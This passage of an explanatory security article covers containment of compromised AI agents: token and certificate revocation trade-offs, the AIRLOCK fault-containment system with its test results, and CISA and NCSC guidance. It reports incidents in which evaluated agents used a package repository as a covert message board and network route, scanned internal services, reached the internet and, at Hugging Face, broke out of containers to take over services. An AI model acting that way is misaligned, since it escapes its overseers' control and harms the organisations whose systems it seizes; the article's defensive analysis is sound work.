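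The last step is to rebuild the cluster from trusted sources, because an intruder can leave other ways back in. When OpenAI investigated its package repository on 5 July, it found an unauthorised user account, plugins that could run commands, and changed settings. It took the repository offline, kept the stored data for investigation and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt system can still have flaws. Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt repository the day after OpenAI's security evaluations resumed.

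### Token lifetimes and the remaining exposure

If a service cannot look up revoked tokens, a stolen token works until it expires. A shorter lifetime reduces the time a thief can use the token but makes agents depend more on the issuer. The table assumes 1,000 agents that replace their tokens after 80 percent of the lifetime, as Kubernetes does with one-hour tokens.

| Token lifetime | Longest exposure after issuing stops | Renewals per minute | Longest issuer outage that interrupts no agent |
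|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 125 | 2 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 21 | 12 minutes |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 0.9 | 4 hours 48 minutes |

The last column follows from the agents' renewal schedule. An agent about to renew a one-hour token has 12 minutes left on it, so it keeps working if the issuer returns within that time. With ten-minute tokens, a routine restart of the issuer could interrupt some agents. The exposure lasts longer if the thief can exchange a token for another credential just before the token expires.

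Token lifetime matters only once someone decides to revoke access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a scan for open services inside its research environment. Responders traced the scan to an evaluation whose agents were using the package repository as a message board and a route through the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI took the repository offline on 5 July, eight days after the alert. One-hour tokens would have added at most an hour to that delay. OpenAI is now developing a tool that lets responders find and stop evaluations by workload, agent type or task.

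A stolen client certificate can expose the cluster for much longer, because Kubernetes cannot revoke individual certificates and the stolen one may not expire for months. Responders can remove the permissions of the user it names, which makes the certificate almost useless but also affects everyone else who uses that name. This does not work if the certificate names the system:masters group.

The remaining option is to replace the authority that signed the certificate. If administrators do this gradually, the API server trusts both the old and new authorities while they issue new certificates, so the stolen certificate keeps working during that time. Removing the old authority right away shuts out the thief, but also every legitimate program that still has an old certificate. Administrators can avoid this choice by giving agents short-lived tokens, or certificates that last hours instead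 of months.

### Containing a fault while healthy agents continue

Revoking a whole cluster's access also stops agents that the problem didn't affect. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to stop only the work that bad data has reached. In its smart-home example, a planning agent produces a corrupted schedule, and an assistant that reads it starts switching a lamp at the wrong times. A separate automation agent controls other devices and never reads the schedule. When a late alert came, agents had typically sent seven wrong lamp commands and would send another 13 if nobody intervened.

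Every machine runs a supervising program, and agents must send all their messages, results and outside actions through it. The supervisor keeps the device credentials, so the agents never hold them. An agent cannot delegate a task with wider permissions than its own. The supervisors also record what each agent has read, and a central coordinator, Airlock, combines these records into a graph of which outputs influenced which tasks.

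When an alert identifies a faulty output, Airlock follows the graph forward to every task that has used it, directly or through other agents. Its simpler response, full quarantine, pauses all those tasks and blocks their output. In the example, this pauses the assistant, while the automation agent continues.

In the other response, Airlock looks for the least disruptive set of restrictions that leaves no path from an affected task to an action the operator wants to protect. It weights each restriction by how much healthy work it is likely to stop, then chooses the set with the lowest total weight, a calculation known as a minimum cut. In the example, Airlock withdraws the assistant's permission to use the lamp but lets the assistant keep answering questions.

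A restriction also has to arrive in time. Airlock counts one as effective only if

t + β + L < d

where t is the current time, β is a planning allowance of 50 milliseconds, L is the expected delay in applying the restriction, normally 400 milliseconds, and d is the earliest time the harmful action could happen. In the smart-home example, the next wrong lamp command was typically 7.6 seconds away, so there was enough time to withdraw the permission.

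Agents keep working during the calculation, so bad data may spread further before the restrictions take effect. Airlock therefore starts with temporary restrictions that are wider than will probably be needed. It waits until every machine has confirmed them and sent its records up to that moment, then recalculates and lifts any that are unnecessary. Zhan and colleagues prove that no affected task can perform a protected action after this confirmation, provided that the supervisors see every action and the alert correctly identifies the source.

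Airlock was compared with the controls in A2A (Google's system for communication between agents) and LangGraph (a framework for building agent workflows). The table shows results for faults in the agents' data. "Healthy work" means work that unaffected tasks completed and did not have to repeat.

| Control | Runs with no faulty action after the alert | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
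| A2A, block the faulty output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| A2A, cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to an earlier checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, minimum cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling the faulty agent often failed because other agents had already read its output. Returning to a checkpoint stopped the fault but repeated 25 outside actions, which could be serious if they were payments. The difference between Airlock's two responses, full quarantine and the minimum cut, was not statistically significant in these tests. But when the fault spread as widely as possible, full quarantine kept 54 percent of healthy work and the minimum cut kept all of it.

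Zhan and colleagues also ran 161 trials with language models controlling real lamps and announcements. In 20 runs without containment, four of the models carried out 75 wrong actions after the alert. With Airlock, none of the models tested carried out any. When the corrupted calendar entry reached every meeting room's agent, full quarantine left all six user questions unanswered, while the minimum cut let the assistant answer five correctly.

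These results depend on favourable conditions. In the main comparisons, the experimenters supplied an alert that correctly identified the fault. In another test, the system's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults, but these were cases of agents exceeding their permissions or time limits, which are easier to notice than a wrong calendar entry. Zhan and colleagues also assume that agents do not try to evade the supervisors and that the operating system is secure. They cite the Hugging Face intrusion as motivation, but Airlock might not have contained it, because the agents broke out of containers and took over the surrounding services.

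The coordinator also falls behind with more than about ten agents on three machines. With 63 agents, only one of 22 runs avoided faulty actions after the alert, so the system is far from ready for a cluster of 100.

Airlock's design gives another reason to use narrow credentials. Each running task has its own credential, so revoking one stops only that task. If several tasks share a credential, revoking it stops them all, and Airlock's fastest method of finding the minimum cut no longer applies.

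### What security agencies ask of organisations

CISA (2026) and its partners released their guidance on 1 May, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion. Besides separate identities and short-lived credentials, they recommend placing high-risk agents in separate domains, preventing agents from changing their own privileges or writing to logs, and testing procedures for containing a compromised agent. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. A company that followed this advice strictly would not let agents prepare transfers from a customer database, however well it confined their credentials.

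The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI systems acted without approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice calls for sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access, and that formal guidance will replace it. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the sandbox should control which resources an agent can communicate with, on its own machine and over a network, and the organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. Earlier NCSC advice, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, recommends using temporary credentials and withdrawing elevated access when a task ends.

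Under the August advice, organisations should also make it easy for outsiders to identify their agents' activity. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect its own agents to it until 20 July. The delay might have been shorter if the network addresses used for OpenAI's evaluations had been known, although some of the agents sent requests through other companies' public services, which would have hidden the source.

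Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warns in a statement from the agency that detecting an incident afterwards will not be enough. The published recommendations do not set a cluster size or a maximum time for revocation, so each organisation has to choose its own. It can measure the revocation time in a drill by withdrawing a test cluster's access and timing how long it takes for every service to refuse its credentials.
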